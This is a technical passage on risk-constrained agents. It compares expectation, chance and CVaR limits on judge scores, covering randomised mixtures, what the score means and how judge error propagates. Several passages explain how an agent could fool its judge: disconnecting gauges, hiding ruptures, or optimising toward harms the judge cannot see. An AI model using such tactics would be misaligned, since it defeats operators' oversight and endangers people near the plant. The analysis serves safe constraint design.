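CVaR needs a separate calculation. Give A a weight of w and C the rest. The mixture scores 1 in a fraction 0.04w of histories. The rest of the worst 5% consists of histories in which C scores 0.15, as long as w is no more than about 83%. Hence

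CVaR = [0.04w + 0.15 · (0.05 − 0.04w)] / 0.05 = 0.15 + 0.68w.

This reaches the limit of 0.2 at w = 0.05/0.68, so the optimal mixture is about 7.4% A and 92.6% C, with a reward of about 7.22.

| Constraint | Best single policy | Reward | Best mixture | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E[S] ≤ 0.05 | A | 10 | A alone | 10 |
| P(S ≥ 0.5) ≤ 0.01 | B | 9 | 25% A, 75% B | 9.25 |
| CVaR ≤ 0.2 | C | 7 | 7.4% A, 92.6% C | 7.22 |

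The CVaR mixture uses A even though B has a much lower CVaR, because all of B's histories score 0.3 and so enter the tail, while only 4% of A's do. Adding just 1.7% of B to C reaches the CVaR limit and raises the reward to only 7.03.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer give an example in which only a random mixture of two actions meets the requirements. Higher payoffs are better in their model. The safe action always pays 5, and the risky action pays 10 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise. The policy must have an expected payoff of at least 6 and an average payoff of at least 2 over the worst 5% of runs. The safe action alone has an expected payoff of only 5, and the risky action alone has a tail average of 0. Choosing the safe action with probability 75% and the risky one otherwise meets both requirements, with an expected payoff of 6 and a tail average of 2.5.

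### Why CVaR doesn't average out

Linear interpolation between C's CVaR of 0.15 and A's of 0.8 gives 0.15 + 0.65w, slightly below the true value. Someone who relied on it would put 7.7% on A and get an actual CVaR of about 0.202, just over the limit. The error is small here, but it can be large enough that a mixture of two acceptable policies is unacceptable.

Let policy F score 1 in 2% of histories and 0 in the rest, and let policy G score 0.4 in every history. Over the worst 5%, F has a CVaR of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and G also has a CVaR of 0.4. An even mixture of F and G scores 1 in 1% of histories, 0.4 in 50% and 0 in 49%. Its CVaR is

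(0.01 · 1 + 0.04 · 0.4) / 0.05 = 0.52.

With a limit of 0.4, both policies pass and their mixture fails.

This happens because F's worst 5%, when F runs alone, consists of 2% that score 1 and 3% that score 0, and the zeros lower the average. In the mixture, histories from G that score 0.4 replace those zeros, so the tail contains the worst 2% of F's histories and 8% of G's, instead of 5% of each. Choosing the worst histories from the combined pool can never give a lower average than taking the same fraction of worst histories from each policy, so the CVaR of a mixture is always at least the weighted average of its members' CVaRs.

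The minimisation formula for CVaR leads to the same conclusion. For a fixed η, the expression η + E[(S − η)+]/α is an average over histories, so it is linear in the mixture weights. But the expression is smallest at η = 0 for F and at η = 0.4 for G, and the mixture must use a single η for both. At η = 0.4 the expression is 0.64 for F and 0.4 for G, which average to 0.52.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer found the effect surprising because most quantities used to constrain a policy are linear under mixing. They illustrate it with the same two actions. Over the worst 5% of runs, the safe action averages 5 and the risky one averages 0. An even mixture also averages 0, whereas linearity would give 2.5. This is because the risky action yields 0 in 10% of its runs, so the even mixture yields 0 in 5% of runs, which is the whole tail. Over the worst 20%, each action averages 5, but any mixture of the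 two averages less, and an even one averages 3.75. A requirement of 5 would therefore force the agent to commit to one action.

The text around their lemma makes clear that the mixture is a random choice between two payoffs. The lemma itself writes it as a weighted sum, which would normally mean that the agent receives a share of both. For such a sum the inequality is reversed, because pooling two risks never worsens the tail average.

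An agent that only minimises CVaR has no reason to randomise between policies, because a mixture's CVaR is never lower than that of its best member. Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, prove that deterministic policies are enough for this aim in a related setting, where CVaR applies to the cost at each step in the long run rather than to a whole history. Randomising can help an agent that maximises CVaR, defined in this case as the average of the best outcomes. Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, find cases where no deterministic policy with a fixed action for each state is optimal, and prove that some optimal policy needs to randomise over at most two actions. In a safety problem, the agent maximises reward and only has to keep CVaR under a limit, so a mixture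 can be worthwhile even though it never improves on the CVaR of its best member.

### Is it a defect that a coin can dilute risk?

The optimal mixtures under the chance and CVaR constraints both include A, which violates both constraints on its own. The same problem arises with more extreme policies. Suppose policy Z earns 100 by running the plant until it explodes, with a score of 1 in every history. Z alone violates all three constraints. But a mixture of 1% Z and 99% B satisfies the chance constraint, for a reward of 9.91. A mixture of about 1% Z and 99% A satisfies the expectation constraint, for a reward of about 10.9, and a mixture of about 0.3% Z with C satisfies the CVaR constraint, for about 7.27. When mixtures are allowed, these constraints limit how often the agent may choose a policy but don't exclude any policy, however harmful.

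If the draw selects Z, a catastrophe is certain, and anyone who knew the result would stop the agent, so a critic can object that the draw does not make Z any safer. The defence is that the operator accepted a 1% probability of catastrophe in advance, and people who live near the plant face the same probability whether it comes from a coin or a faulty valve. If 1,000 plants follow the mixture of A and B, about 250 will run A and about ten of those will have a catastrophe, as many as one would expect if each plant had a 1% chance for any other reason.

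This dispute depends on what the tolerance δ is for. If δ is an amount of harm that may be traded for reward wherever the trade is best, mixing is efficient. If δ is meant only for accidents that the operator can't reasonably prevent, a policy that chooses at random whether to cause a catastrophe misuses it. The constraint is the same in both cases, and an optimiser will trade harm for reward whichever purpose was intended.

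Banning random choices doesn't solve the problem, because a deterministic policy could run Z whenever the last two digits of the first sensor reading are 00. If those digits are evenly distributed and unrelated to the plant's safety, the result is the same as running Z with 1% probability. Policies that react to events during a run can use many such signals. All three constraints depend only on the distribution of scores, so they give the same result for this policy, the mixture, and a policy with the same score distribution whose catastrophes are true accidents.

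One remedy is to require every policy in the draw to meet the limit by itself. Under the chance constraint, the optimum then returns to B with a reward of 9, which in this example is 0.25 lower than without the rule. The rule also guarantees that the mixture as a whole meets the limit under expectation and chance constraints, but not under CVaR, as F and G show. Someone who wants both guarantees under CVaR has to check each member of the mixture and the mixture itself.

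F and G illustrate the opposite complaint, that CVaR is too strict about mixtures. If the operator accepts both F and G, it seems unreasonable to object to a coin toss between them, since either result is acceptable. Under the principle decision theorists call betweenness, a mixture of two options should rank no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) studies the special case in which two equally risky options must keep the same risk when mixed. CVaR violates this condition because F and G each have a CVaR of 0.4, while their mixture has a CVaR of 0.52.

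Replacing CVaR with another spectral measure wouldn't help, because the ordinary average is the only one that satisfies betweenness. *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions* (Wang and Wu, 2022) shows that, within a broad class that includes all spectral measures, the only measures with this property are the average, the quantiles, weighted averages of the highest and lowest possible values, and rescaled versions of these. VaR satisfies betweenness because it is a quantile, but a limit on VaR has the same gaps as a chance constraint.

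Wang and Wu also prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Their result concerns continuous measures for which adding a fixed amount to every outcome shifts the measure by a corresponding amount, as it does for CVaR. If such a measure never rates a pool of risks as worse than the weighted average of its parts, it must rate some mixture as worse than the weighted average of its parts, unless the measure is a multiple of the ordinary average. They explain that pooling risks reduces variability, while mixing them by drawing lots increases it. If one policy always scores 0 and another always scores 0.4, sharing the work equally gives a constant 0.2, but a coin toss gives 0 or 0.4. A measure that rewards the reduction in variability will tend to penalise the increase. This result weakens the case for calling CVaR's behaviour a defect, but it doesn't require a mixture to be worse than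 both of its members, as the mixture of F and G is.

Expectiles avoid that stronger failure without penalising pooling. An expectile is the level m at which the average excess above m, multiplied by a fixed weight, equals the average shortfall below m. Delbaen and colleagues confirm that expectiles with weights of at least 1 are the only coherent measures that can be obtained as the best forecast under a suitable scoring rule. For every measure that can be obtained this way, mixing equally risky options leaves the risk unchanged. With a weight of about 32.7, F and G both have an expectile of 0.4, and so does every mixture of the two.

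With the same weight, the expectile is about 0.58 for A, 0.3 for B and about 0.12 for C, so a limit of 0.2 selects C, as the CVaR constraint does. But at this weight, the operator can meet the expectile limit with a mixture containing about 18% A, compared with 7.4% under CVaR, even though the expectile treats F and G more consistently.

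## What must the score mean, and how accurate must it be?

In the four-policy example, policy B scores 0.3 in every history. That score could mean that the history has a 30% chance of containing a catastrophe, that it contains a harm 30% as bad as the worst one, or that 30% of a panel would call it catastrophic. B passes or fails the same constraints under all three meanings, but those results make more sense under some meanings than others.

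### A score as the chance of catastrophe

A finished history does not always show whether a catastrophe happened. Suppose a pressure gauge at the chemical plant drops to zero on day 12. A ruptured underground pipe or a broken gauge could explain the reading, and nothing else in the record shows which it was, so the judge can only give a probability that a catastrophe happened.

Write K for the truth, with K = 1 if there was a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The judge is calibrated under a policy if a fraction s of the histories that score s are catastrophic:

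P(K = 1 | S = s) = s.

By the law of total expectation, an overall average equals the average of the averages within groups. Grouping the histories by score gives

P(K = 1) = E[P(K = 1 | S)] = E[S].

The average score is therefore the policy's probability of catastrophe, which is 4% for A, 30% for B and 1.5% for C. If 1,000 plants follow B, about 300 of them will have a catastrophe. Yet B passes a 1% limit on the chance of scoring 0.5 or more, because there is no single record from which the judge considers a catastrophe at least 50% likely. On the probability reading, the chance constraint limits how often the judge finds strong evidence of a catastrophe, and such evidence can be much rarer than catastrophes.

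CVaR can also understate the danger. The truth K is itself a yes-or-no score, so its CVaR is 1 whenever the probability of catastrophe is at least α. For B at α = 0.05 it is 1, while the CVaR of B's scores is only 0.3. In general,

CVaR_α(S) ≤ CVaR_α(K) = min(1, E[S]/α).

This follows because the hinge in the minimisation formula for CVaR is convex, so its average over the possible truths is never below its value at the score. For example, for histories that score 0.3, a hinge at η = 0.2 gives 0.1 when applied to the score. Applied to the truth, it gives 0.8 in 30% of cases and 0 in the others, an average of 0.24. The inequality holds for every score and every η, so it also holds for the minimum over η. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) use a general form of it in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, with the expected loss given some information in place of the loss itself.

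| Policy | CVaR of the scores | Probability of catastrophe | CVaR of the catastrophe itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4% | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 30% | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.5% | 0.3 |

The two CVaRs agree for A because the judge is always certain about A's histories. C was the best policy under a CVaR limit of 0.2, but it exceeds that limit when the CVaR is computed on actual catastrophes. A designer who wants a CVaR of at most 0.2 for actual catastrophes should require E[S] ≤ 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.01. Of the four policies, only the idle policy D meets this condition.

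The gap between the two CVaRs depends on how much the record reveals. Suppose a policy causes a catastrophe 30% of the time. A judge with complete information gives a score of 1 to 30% of its histories and 0 to the rest. A judge with no information about individual histories gives 0.3 to all of them. Both judges are calibrated and give an average score of 0.3. But with the second judge, the chance of a score of 0.5 or more drops from 30% to 0, and the CVaR from 1 to 0.3. An agent could therefore meet a chance or CVaR constraint by disconnecting the gauges that supply the record, without preventing any catastrophes. Disconnecting them doesn't lower the average score if the judge is calibrated.

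*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) uses predicted probabilities of catastrophe in this averaged form, but as a penalty rather than a limit. The agent first trains in environments where mistakes are harmless, such as simulators, and learns to predict which states are catastrophic (for example, a running robot's head touching the floor). In a new environment, it chooses the plan with the highest expected reward minus a multiple of the predicted chances of catastrophe, summed over the plan's steps.

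### Calibrated under which policy?

A judge can be calibrated for one policy and badly miscalibrated for another. Suppose 10% of past histories with a dead gauge included a hidden pipe rupture, so the judge gives every such history a score of 0.1. A new agent then disconnects the gauge whenever it notices signs of a rupture. Nearly all histories with a dead gauge now include a hidden rupture, but the judge still scores them 0.1, so their average score understates the probability of a rupture almost tenfold.

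A judge that uses everything in the record avoids this problem. The right score for a history h is

P(K = 1 | h) = P^π(h and K = 1) / P^π(h).

The policy's probabilities for the actions in h appear in both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so they cancel. Only the environment's probabilities remain, so the right score for a history is the same under every policy. In the example, the signs that the agent noticed are part of the history, and a judge that took them into account would give a score near 1. The policy's probabilities cancel only if the record contains everything the agent saw. If the agent has information that the judge can't read, its actions can be evidence about the hidden facts, and the right score then depends on the policy.

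Most histories of a reasonably safe agent score close to 0, so small errors there can greatly affect the average. Suppose 1% of the histories that the judge scores 0 contain a catastrophe it can't detect. Then the true probability of catastrophe for A is about 5% instead of 4%. For a policy that always scores 0, it is 1% instead of 0, which is all that a strict limit like 0.01 allows.

Checking for such errors requires many histories whose true outcomes are known. Suppose the judge gives each history a score of 0.01, and the true catastrophe rate might be 1% or 2%. An evaluator would expect about 10 or 20 catastrophes in 1,000 histories, which is usually enough to tell the rates apart. In 100 histories, the evaluator would expect about 1 or 2 and learn very little.

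### A score as the severity of harm

If the score measures severity, B is certain to cause moderate harm, and A has a 4% chance of causing the worst possible harm. There is then a clear reason to limit the tail, because an average treats A the same as a policy that scores 0.04 in every history. A town might be able to repair a little damage every month but never recover from an explosion.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, suggest that the expectation is an inadequate measure of risk, since passengers would not be reassured to hear that their self-driving car does not crash on average. Planning for the worst case is too cautious, because a car that must never crash could never be driven. They recommend a class of measures that includes the expectation, the worst case and many measures between them, such as CVaR. They consider chance constraints suitable for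 yes-or-no events like collisions, but not for harms of varying size.

A designer could instead keep the average and change the scores, so that an explosion counts for far more than many small spills. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this can become "cost function hacking" and make a robot behave irrationally. Whether CVaR is an improvement depends on where the severity scores come from.

If the scores measure lives or money lost, they don't reflect any attitude to risk, and a CVaR limit can add one. But suppose the designer asked people what probability of an explosion would be as bad as a spill that was certain to happen. They said 30%, so the spill got a score of 0.3. Scores set this way already reflect their attitude to risk. If their preferences over gambles are consistent in the way expected utility theory requires, the average score ranks policies as they would. They regard B as equivalent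 to a 30% chance of an explosion, and so as much worse than A. A CVaR limit of 0.4, which accepts B and rejects A, would contradict their answers.

### Scales that only rank harms

Expectation and CVaR constraints need a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of the differences between scores are meaningful, whereas a chance constraint needs only an order and a threshold. For example, relabelling the scores 0.15, 0.3 and 1 as 0.02, 0.04 and 1, with 0 unchanged, keeps the harms in the same order but changes the gaps between scores.

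| Policy | Reward | Old CVaR | New CVaR | P(S ≥ 0.5), old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| B | 9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |

With a CVaR limit of 0.2, the optimal policy changes from C to B, because B now meets the limit and has a higher reward than C. Under the chance constraint, B is optimal on both scales. B's average score falls from 0.3 to 0.04, the same as A's. A remains optimal under an expectation limit of 0.05, but with a limit of 0.01 the optimal policy changes from D to C.

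Relabelling the CVaR limit along with the scores does not always preserve the original constraint. Lowering the limit from 0.2 to 0.03 makes C optimal again, but only because the worst 5% of histories have a single score under B and a single score under C. If the tail is 20% wide, A has a CVaR of 0.2 and B has a CVaR of 0.3 on the old scale, so a limit of 0.25 accepts A and rejects B. On the new scale, A still has a CVaR of 0.2 but B has 0.04, so any limit that accepts A also accepts B.

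If a strictly increasing function f relabels both the scores and the threshold τ, the probability of reaching the threshold doesn't change, because S ≥ τ exactly when f(S) ≥ f(τ). Quantiles such as VaR follow the relabelling too, meaning that the quantile of the relabelled scores is the relabelled quantile. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this rule for finite samples. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) calls the property ordinal covariance and reports that Chambers used it in 2009 to characterise quantiles. Averages and CVaRs do follow a relabelling that multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

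If a score is the probability of a catastrophe, the designer can't freely replace it with a different one, because if the old scores are calibrated, the new ones are not. We can check which are right using data on actual catastrophes. If a score measures severity instead, we can't use such data to determine whether a spill is 30% or 4% as bad as an explosion.

### What does coherence add?

Much of the criticism of VaR rests on *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which proposed four properties for measures of financial risk and called measures with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone apply the properties to robots by imagining an agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs.

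| Property | Requirement | In terms of the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one cost is never above another, its risk isn't either | A robot that always costs less needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | Adding a fixed amount to the cost adds the same amount to the risk | A certain extra cost raises the deposit by that cost |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling the cost doubles the risk | Changing the currency changes only the units |
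| Subadditivity | The risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks | Two robots together need no more than both deposits |

The average and CVaR have all four properties, though CVaR has them only if tied scores are treated carefully. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that the plain average beyond a quantile is coherent only if all distributions are continuous. VaR lacks subadditivity, so two independent plants that follow A can each meet a VaR limit that the pair fails.

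*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) presents CVaR, also called expected shortfall, as a natural remedy where VaR fails to distinguish portfolios with different levels of risk. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) describes it as the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and is never below VaR. Any measure with those properties is therefore at least as strict as CVaR.

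How much this matters for a judge's scores depends on what the scores mean. Majumdar and Pavone assume that costs are in money, which puts them on a cardinal scale. Without such a scale, translation invariance and positive homogeneity have little meaning. Subadditivity also requires that adding scores makes sense. The damage at two plants can be added, but adding two catastrophe probabilities of 0.6 gives 1.2, which is the expected number of catastrophes and not a probability.

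Subadditivity has critics within finance as well. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* argues that subadditivity can let the risk of a shortfall rise when two companies merge. Suppose two independent firms each lose 1 with probability 10% and otherwise lose nothing. Each firm's CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes is 1, so each sets aside 1 and can always cover its loss. After a merger, the joint loss is 2 with probability 1% and 1 with probability 18%. Its CVaR is (0.01 · 2 + 0.04 · 1) / 0.05 = 1.2, so the merged firm sets aside 1.2 and falls short by 0.8 in 1% of cases. This objection concerns reserves that have to cover losses, so it has less force against a safety limit, which involves no reserve.

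*Subadditivity re–examined* defends VaR on different grounds. It finds that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to use a more complicated measure. That finding concerns financial portfolios and may not hold for a judge that gives most histories a score of 0 and a few a score of 1. The two plants that follow A have such scores, and VaR is not subadditive for them.

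### A score as a panel's vote

Suppose that 20 people read each history and vote on whether it is catastrophic, and that the score is the share who vote yes. Let p₁ be the probability that the policy produces a history that the first member calls catastrophic, and so on. Then

E[S] = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀) / 20,

whether or not the members tend to vote together. The average score is the panel's average catastrophe probability. An expectation limit of 0.05 therefore allows a policy whose every history one member calls catastrophic, as long as the other 19 never do.

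The threshold τ in a chance constraint sets how many members must vote yes for a history to count as catastrophic. The rule requires ten votes at τ = 0.5, one at τ = 0.05, and a unanimous vote at τ = 1. Since only 21 scores are possible, some different thresholds have the same effect. For example, 0.51 and 0.55 both require 11 votes. Under B, six members vote yes on every history, so B passes whenever the rule requires seven or more.

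The scores don't show whether the same six members always object. If they do, those six see a catastrophe every time and the other 14 never see one. If the objectors change from history to history, every member might see a catastrophe 30% of the time. Each member's verdicts would then have a CVaR of 1 over the worst 5%, although the panel's score has a CVaR of 0.3. Because CVaR is subadditive and positively homogeneous, the panel's CVaR can never exceed the average of its members' CVaRs, but it can be far lower.

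The meaning of the score also depends on why the members disagree. If they disagree about whether the pipe burst, the share who vote "catastrophe" is a rough estimate of a probability, and the case for the expectation constraint applies. If they agree that it burst but disagree about whether a leak of that size is a catastrophe, more evidence won't resolve the disagreement. The threshold then determines what share of members must consider such a leak a catastrophe for it to count as one.

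A panel can also be an ensemble of models. Zhang and colleagues train models across many environments, so that their predictions reflect uncertainty about an unfamiliar one, and then average the models' catastrophe probabilities. An average of 0.3 could mean that every model predicts 0.3, or that three in ten predict 1 and the rest predict 0.

Drawing a new panel for each history adds noise to the scores. Suppose 30% of a large population would vote yes on each of B's histories. Random panels of 20 then give an average score of 0.3, but in about 4.8% of panels at least ten members vote yes, which gives a score of 0.5 or more. B now fails the 1% limit on such scores, and its CVaR over the worst 5% rises from 0.3 to about 0.52. The inequality from the probability reading applies here because each noisy score equals the population's share on average. Such noise leaves the expectation unchanged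 and can raise CVaR but cannot lower it.

### How far can judge error move each measure?

If the judge's score S for each history is within ε of the correct score S*, then the average and the CVaR are each off by at most ε. For CVaR, this is because S always lies between S* − ε and S* + ε, and shifting every score by ε shifts the CVaR by ε. But even a small error can change the probability of reaching a threshold from 1 to 0. This happens if every history should score 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and the judge gives every history 0.49.

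A limit on the judge's average error is a weaker guarantee, because an average error of ε can change the CVaR by up to ε/α. For any η, the error changes the average of the hinge by at most ε, and the CVaR formula divides that average by α. For example, suppose that 1% of histories should score 1 but the judge gives them 0, and that all other histories correctly score 0. The average error is only 0.01, but the true CVaR over the worst 5% is 0.2, while the CVaR computed from the judge's scores is 0. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) proves the same bound with ε as the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in scores that turns one distribution into the other.

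| Size of the judge's error | E[S] moves by up to | P(S ≥ τ) moves by up to | CVaR moves by up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ε in every history | ε | 1 | ε |
| ε on average | ε | 1 | ε/α |
| Any size, but only in a fraction q of histories | q | q | q/α |

Comparing the columns directly can mislead, because the limits differ in size too. With q = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the probability of reaching the threshold moves by up to 0.01 and the CVaR by up to 0.2. If the tolerance is 1% and the CVaR limit is 0.2, these errors are equally serious, because each can be as large as the limit itself.

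The errors would be harder to control if scores had no upper limit, for instance if the judge reported the number of deaths. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) studies losses that are occasionally enormous. Its bounds contain the same factor of 1/α. But when a fraction q of the distribution changes, the possible change in CVaR shrinks at best in proportion to the square root of q, so halving q reduces it by less than a third. The paper also constructs a case with two options, one clearly better, in which a single observation can change which option looks better in the data. Capping scores at 1 removes this dependence on enormous losses, but it also gives all harms above the cap the same score.

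If the designer knows that no score is off by more than ε, lowering d, κ or τ by ε is a sufficient safety margin for the corresponding constraint. The margin on τ works because every history that should reach τ still gets at least τ − ε. When only the average error is known, κ has to fall by ε/α, where ε is now the average error. With an average error of 0.01 and α = 0.05, that reduces a CVaR limit of 0.2 to 0. No margin on τ alone is safe, since the judge could be badly wrong about a few histories, so the designer would have to tighten δ as well.

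### Why optimisation finds the errors

A limit on average error also has to hold for the policy the agent ends up using, and optimisation makes that less likely. Suppose the judge can't detect slow leaks into the groundwater. Under A these occur in 0.1% of histories, so an evaluator who tests the judge on A's histories measures an average error of about 0.001. Another policy skips maintenance, causes such a leak every time and earns a reward of 12. Because the judge gives all its histories a score of 0, this policy meets all three constraints. Its reward is also higher than A's, so it is optimal under each constraint even though the judge's average error on its histories is 1.

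Harmful policies can also pass by chance. Suppose 1,000 policies each have a true average score of 0.06, and a judge is equally likely to overstate or understate each average by 0.02. If the limit is 0.05, about 500 policies will appear to score 0.04 and pass. The judge's errors average out over all 1,000 policies, but it understates the score of every policy that passes. The more policies the optimiser compares, the more likely it is to find one with both a high reward and an understated score. An error limit that holds for every history protects against both problems, because it also holds for every policy.

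Under a chance constraint, an agent that gains from harm also pushes its scores to just under τ. If those scores are even slightly too low, the correct scores for nearly all histories are above τ.

Embrechts and colleagues prove a related result for investors. They call a risk measure robust if the risk of an optimised position changes only slightly when reality differs slightly from the model. In one of their problems, an investor minimises VaR subject to a budget and a maximum loss of m. The best position typically loses m with a probability equal to the tail fraction and a fixed smaller amount otherwise. The jump between the two losses lies exactly at the quantile that VaR measures, so a slight error in the model can raise the VaR from the smaller loss to m. VaR is not robust in any of the three problems they study, while CVaR generally is.

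Earlier research had found VaR to be the more robust measure, but it applied both measures to the same position. Embrechts and colleagues reply that investors choose their positions with the rule in mind, so those under a VaR rule will hold different positions from those under a CVaR rule. They suggest that large losses with a small probability, which VaR doesn't measure, can explain why many large banks' strategies failed before the financial crisis. CVaR can lose its robustness if errors in the model allow losses with an infinite average, but scores between 0 and 1 always have a finite average.

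They also test a version of the VaR problem that guards against every model error up to a given size, much like a safety margin on τ. In the one case they solve, VaR becomes robust, but the best position still has a small probability of a large loss. So a margin protects against misjudged scores near the threshold but doesn't limit how severe the histories beyond it are.

### The case for a threshold

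People who can't agree whether a spill is 30% or 4% as bad as an explosion may still agree that an explosion is unacceptable and a spill is not. A chance constraint requires only that they agree which outcomes are unacceptable. The threshold can also be a plain description, such as "a release that forces an evacuation", so that an inspector can check compliance by counting events. A later version of *Subadditivity re–examined* reports that banks and their regulators clearly preferred VaR to expected shortfall for similar practical reasons. VaR needed less data, was easier to test against later results and was sometimes easier to calculate.

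A threshold also makes some judge errors harmless. If a judge scores a 0.7 outcome as 0.9, the CVaR will be wrong, but a chance constraint with τ = 0.5 is unaffected because both scores are above the threshold.

Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has since moved the other way, changing its guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk. A threshold also doesn't remove the dispute about severity, because people who disagree about how bad a spill is may also disagree about whether it crosses the threshold. In the four-policy example, moving τ from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the optimal policy from B to C. The case for a threshold is weaker still if the score is read as a probability, because the scale is then no longer a matter of opinion and the constraint allows B to cause a catastrophe 30% of the time.

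A threshold works best in a wide gap between the scores of acceptable and unacceptable harms. None of the four policies ever scores between 0.3 and 1, so with τ = 0.5, the judge could be off by almost 0.2 in every history without changing any verdict. But an agent that can adjust how much harm it does has a reason to cause harms that score in that gap.

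## How do the optimal policies behave as a history unfolds?

An agent chooses its actions one at a time, so part of its history is already fixed by the middle of a run. How much that part should affect the next action depends on the constraint.

### What does the agent need to remember?

Suppose for now that the score is a running total, such as litres of chemical spilled. Under an expectation constraint, the agent can act as if each litre carried a fixed penalty that is subtracted from its reward. Litres already spilled add the same amount to the total whatever the agent does next, so the best action depends only on the current state of the plant.

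*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) cites Altman's general result that, when the constraint limits an expected sum, stationary policies can achieve the same expected reward as policies that use the whole history. A stationary policy gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state. Randomising lets the agent use up the limit exactly, but the agent doesn't have to do it often. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), describe optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits how much randomisation a run requires, whereas a stationary policy may randomise infinitely often.

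Under a chance constraint, another litre matters only if it brings the total to the threshold. The agent therefore needs to know its remaining budget, which is the threshold minus the total so far.

If the score records only whether the plant ever left its safe range, one bit of memory is enough to track it. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) adds a flag to the state that equals 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. The flag can drop only once, so the expected number of drops equals the probability of a violation. This turns the chance constraint into a limit on an expected sum, though in a larger state space. The paper also adds a variable that tracks time, because the reward is discounted and the constraint is not, which can make the best action depend on time.

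CVaR uses a hinge that counts only the part of the total cost above a threshold η. For a fixed η, the agent therefore needs to know its accumulated cost relative to η. *Sequential Optimization of CVaR* (Ding and Feinberg, 2023) describes this approach and an alternative that tracks a changing tail fraction.

To see how the tail fraction changes, suppose a pump fails in 10% of histories. After a failure, 10% of histories end in an explosion and score 1, and the other 90% end in a small leak and score 0.1. Without a failure the score is 0. The worst 5% of all histories consist of 1% with an explosion and 4% with a leak, so the CVaR is

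(0.01 · 1 + 0.04 · 0.1) / 0.05 = 0.28.

These histories are the worst half of those in which the pump fails. The tail fraction therefore rises from 5% to 50% when the pump fails and drops to 0 when it doesn't. The average over the worst 50% after a failure is again 0.28. Ding and Feinberg study CVaR minimisation, which is difficult because the agent knows the tail fraction only at the start. Later values come from a worst-case calculation in which an imaginary opponent distributes the tail among the possible next states. They show how to recover an optimal policy without observing those values.

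| Requirement on a total of step-by-step costs | What the agent needs besides the current state |
|---|---|
| Limit on the average | Nothing, if reward and cost have the same discounting |
| Limit on the chance of ever leaving the safe range | Whether it has happened yet |
| Limit on the chance that the total reaches τ | The remaining budget |
| Limit on CVaR | The accumulated cost relative to η |

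A judge's score need not be a sum of this kind, because the judge might give a high score to a combination of events, such as a valve opened on day 3 and a pump restarted on day 12. The agent then has to remember that the valve was opened, even under an expectation constraint, unless the plant's current state shows it. In general, the agent needs whatever part of the record can still affect the final score.

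Limits on long-run averages are an exception, because a near-optimal policy can depend on the current state alone. In *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), Ross and Varadarajan require the long-run average cost to stay within a limit with probability one. They show that if any policy meets this requirement, stationary policies can meet it with rewards arbitrarily close to the best. No finite stretch of a run changes its long-run average, so there is no budget to use up. Their earlier paper, *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989), reports that this requirement and a limit on the expected average have different feasible and optimal policies in many nontrivial problems.

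### An example with two actions

Castellano and colleagues illustrate the role of memory with a one-state problem. Going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage and leaves the agent in the same state. Going right ends the run. The score is the damage count, which has no upper limit.

If the average damage may be at most c, the optimal stationary policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at every step. For c = 5, this probability is 5/6 and the average damage is exactly 5, but individual runs vary widely. One run in six ends immediately with no damage and no reward. A run causes more than 5 units of damage if its first six moves are all to the left, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%.

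If the damage may never exceed 5, the optimal policy goes left five times and then right. It isn't stationary, because it takes different actions in the same state. The only stationary policy that meets this limit always goes right and earns nothing, since a policy with any fixed positive probability of going left could go left six times in a row.

In a second version, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The agent should now keep going left until it has caused five units of damage, so it has to count damage instead of moves. It always earns at least 5, and earns 5/0.6, or about 8.3, on average. The optimal stationary policy under a mean limit of 5 earns the same average, but still has a 33% chance of exceeding 5 units of damage.

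Castellano and colleagues conclude that a policy can be optimal under an expectation constraint and still perform very poorly on safety. Two results that they don't state follow from the original version of the example and qualify that conclusion.

Going left exactly five times is also optimal under the mean limit. Reward and damage are equal in every run, so any policy with an average damage of 5 earns an average reward of 5. The policy could cause 5 units of damage in every run, or 500 units in 1% of runs and none in the rest. The expectation constraint permits this variability but doesn't require it, and the 33% comes from choosing a stationary policy. The tie depends on every move left earning the same reward. If each further move left earned slightly more than the last, a policy with rare, very long runs would be strictly better. If each earned slightly less, going left exactly five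 times would be the only optimum.

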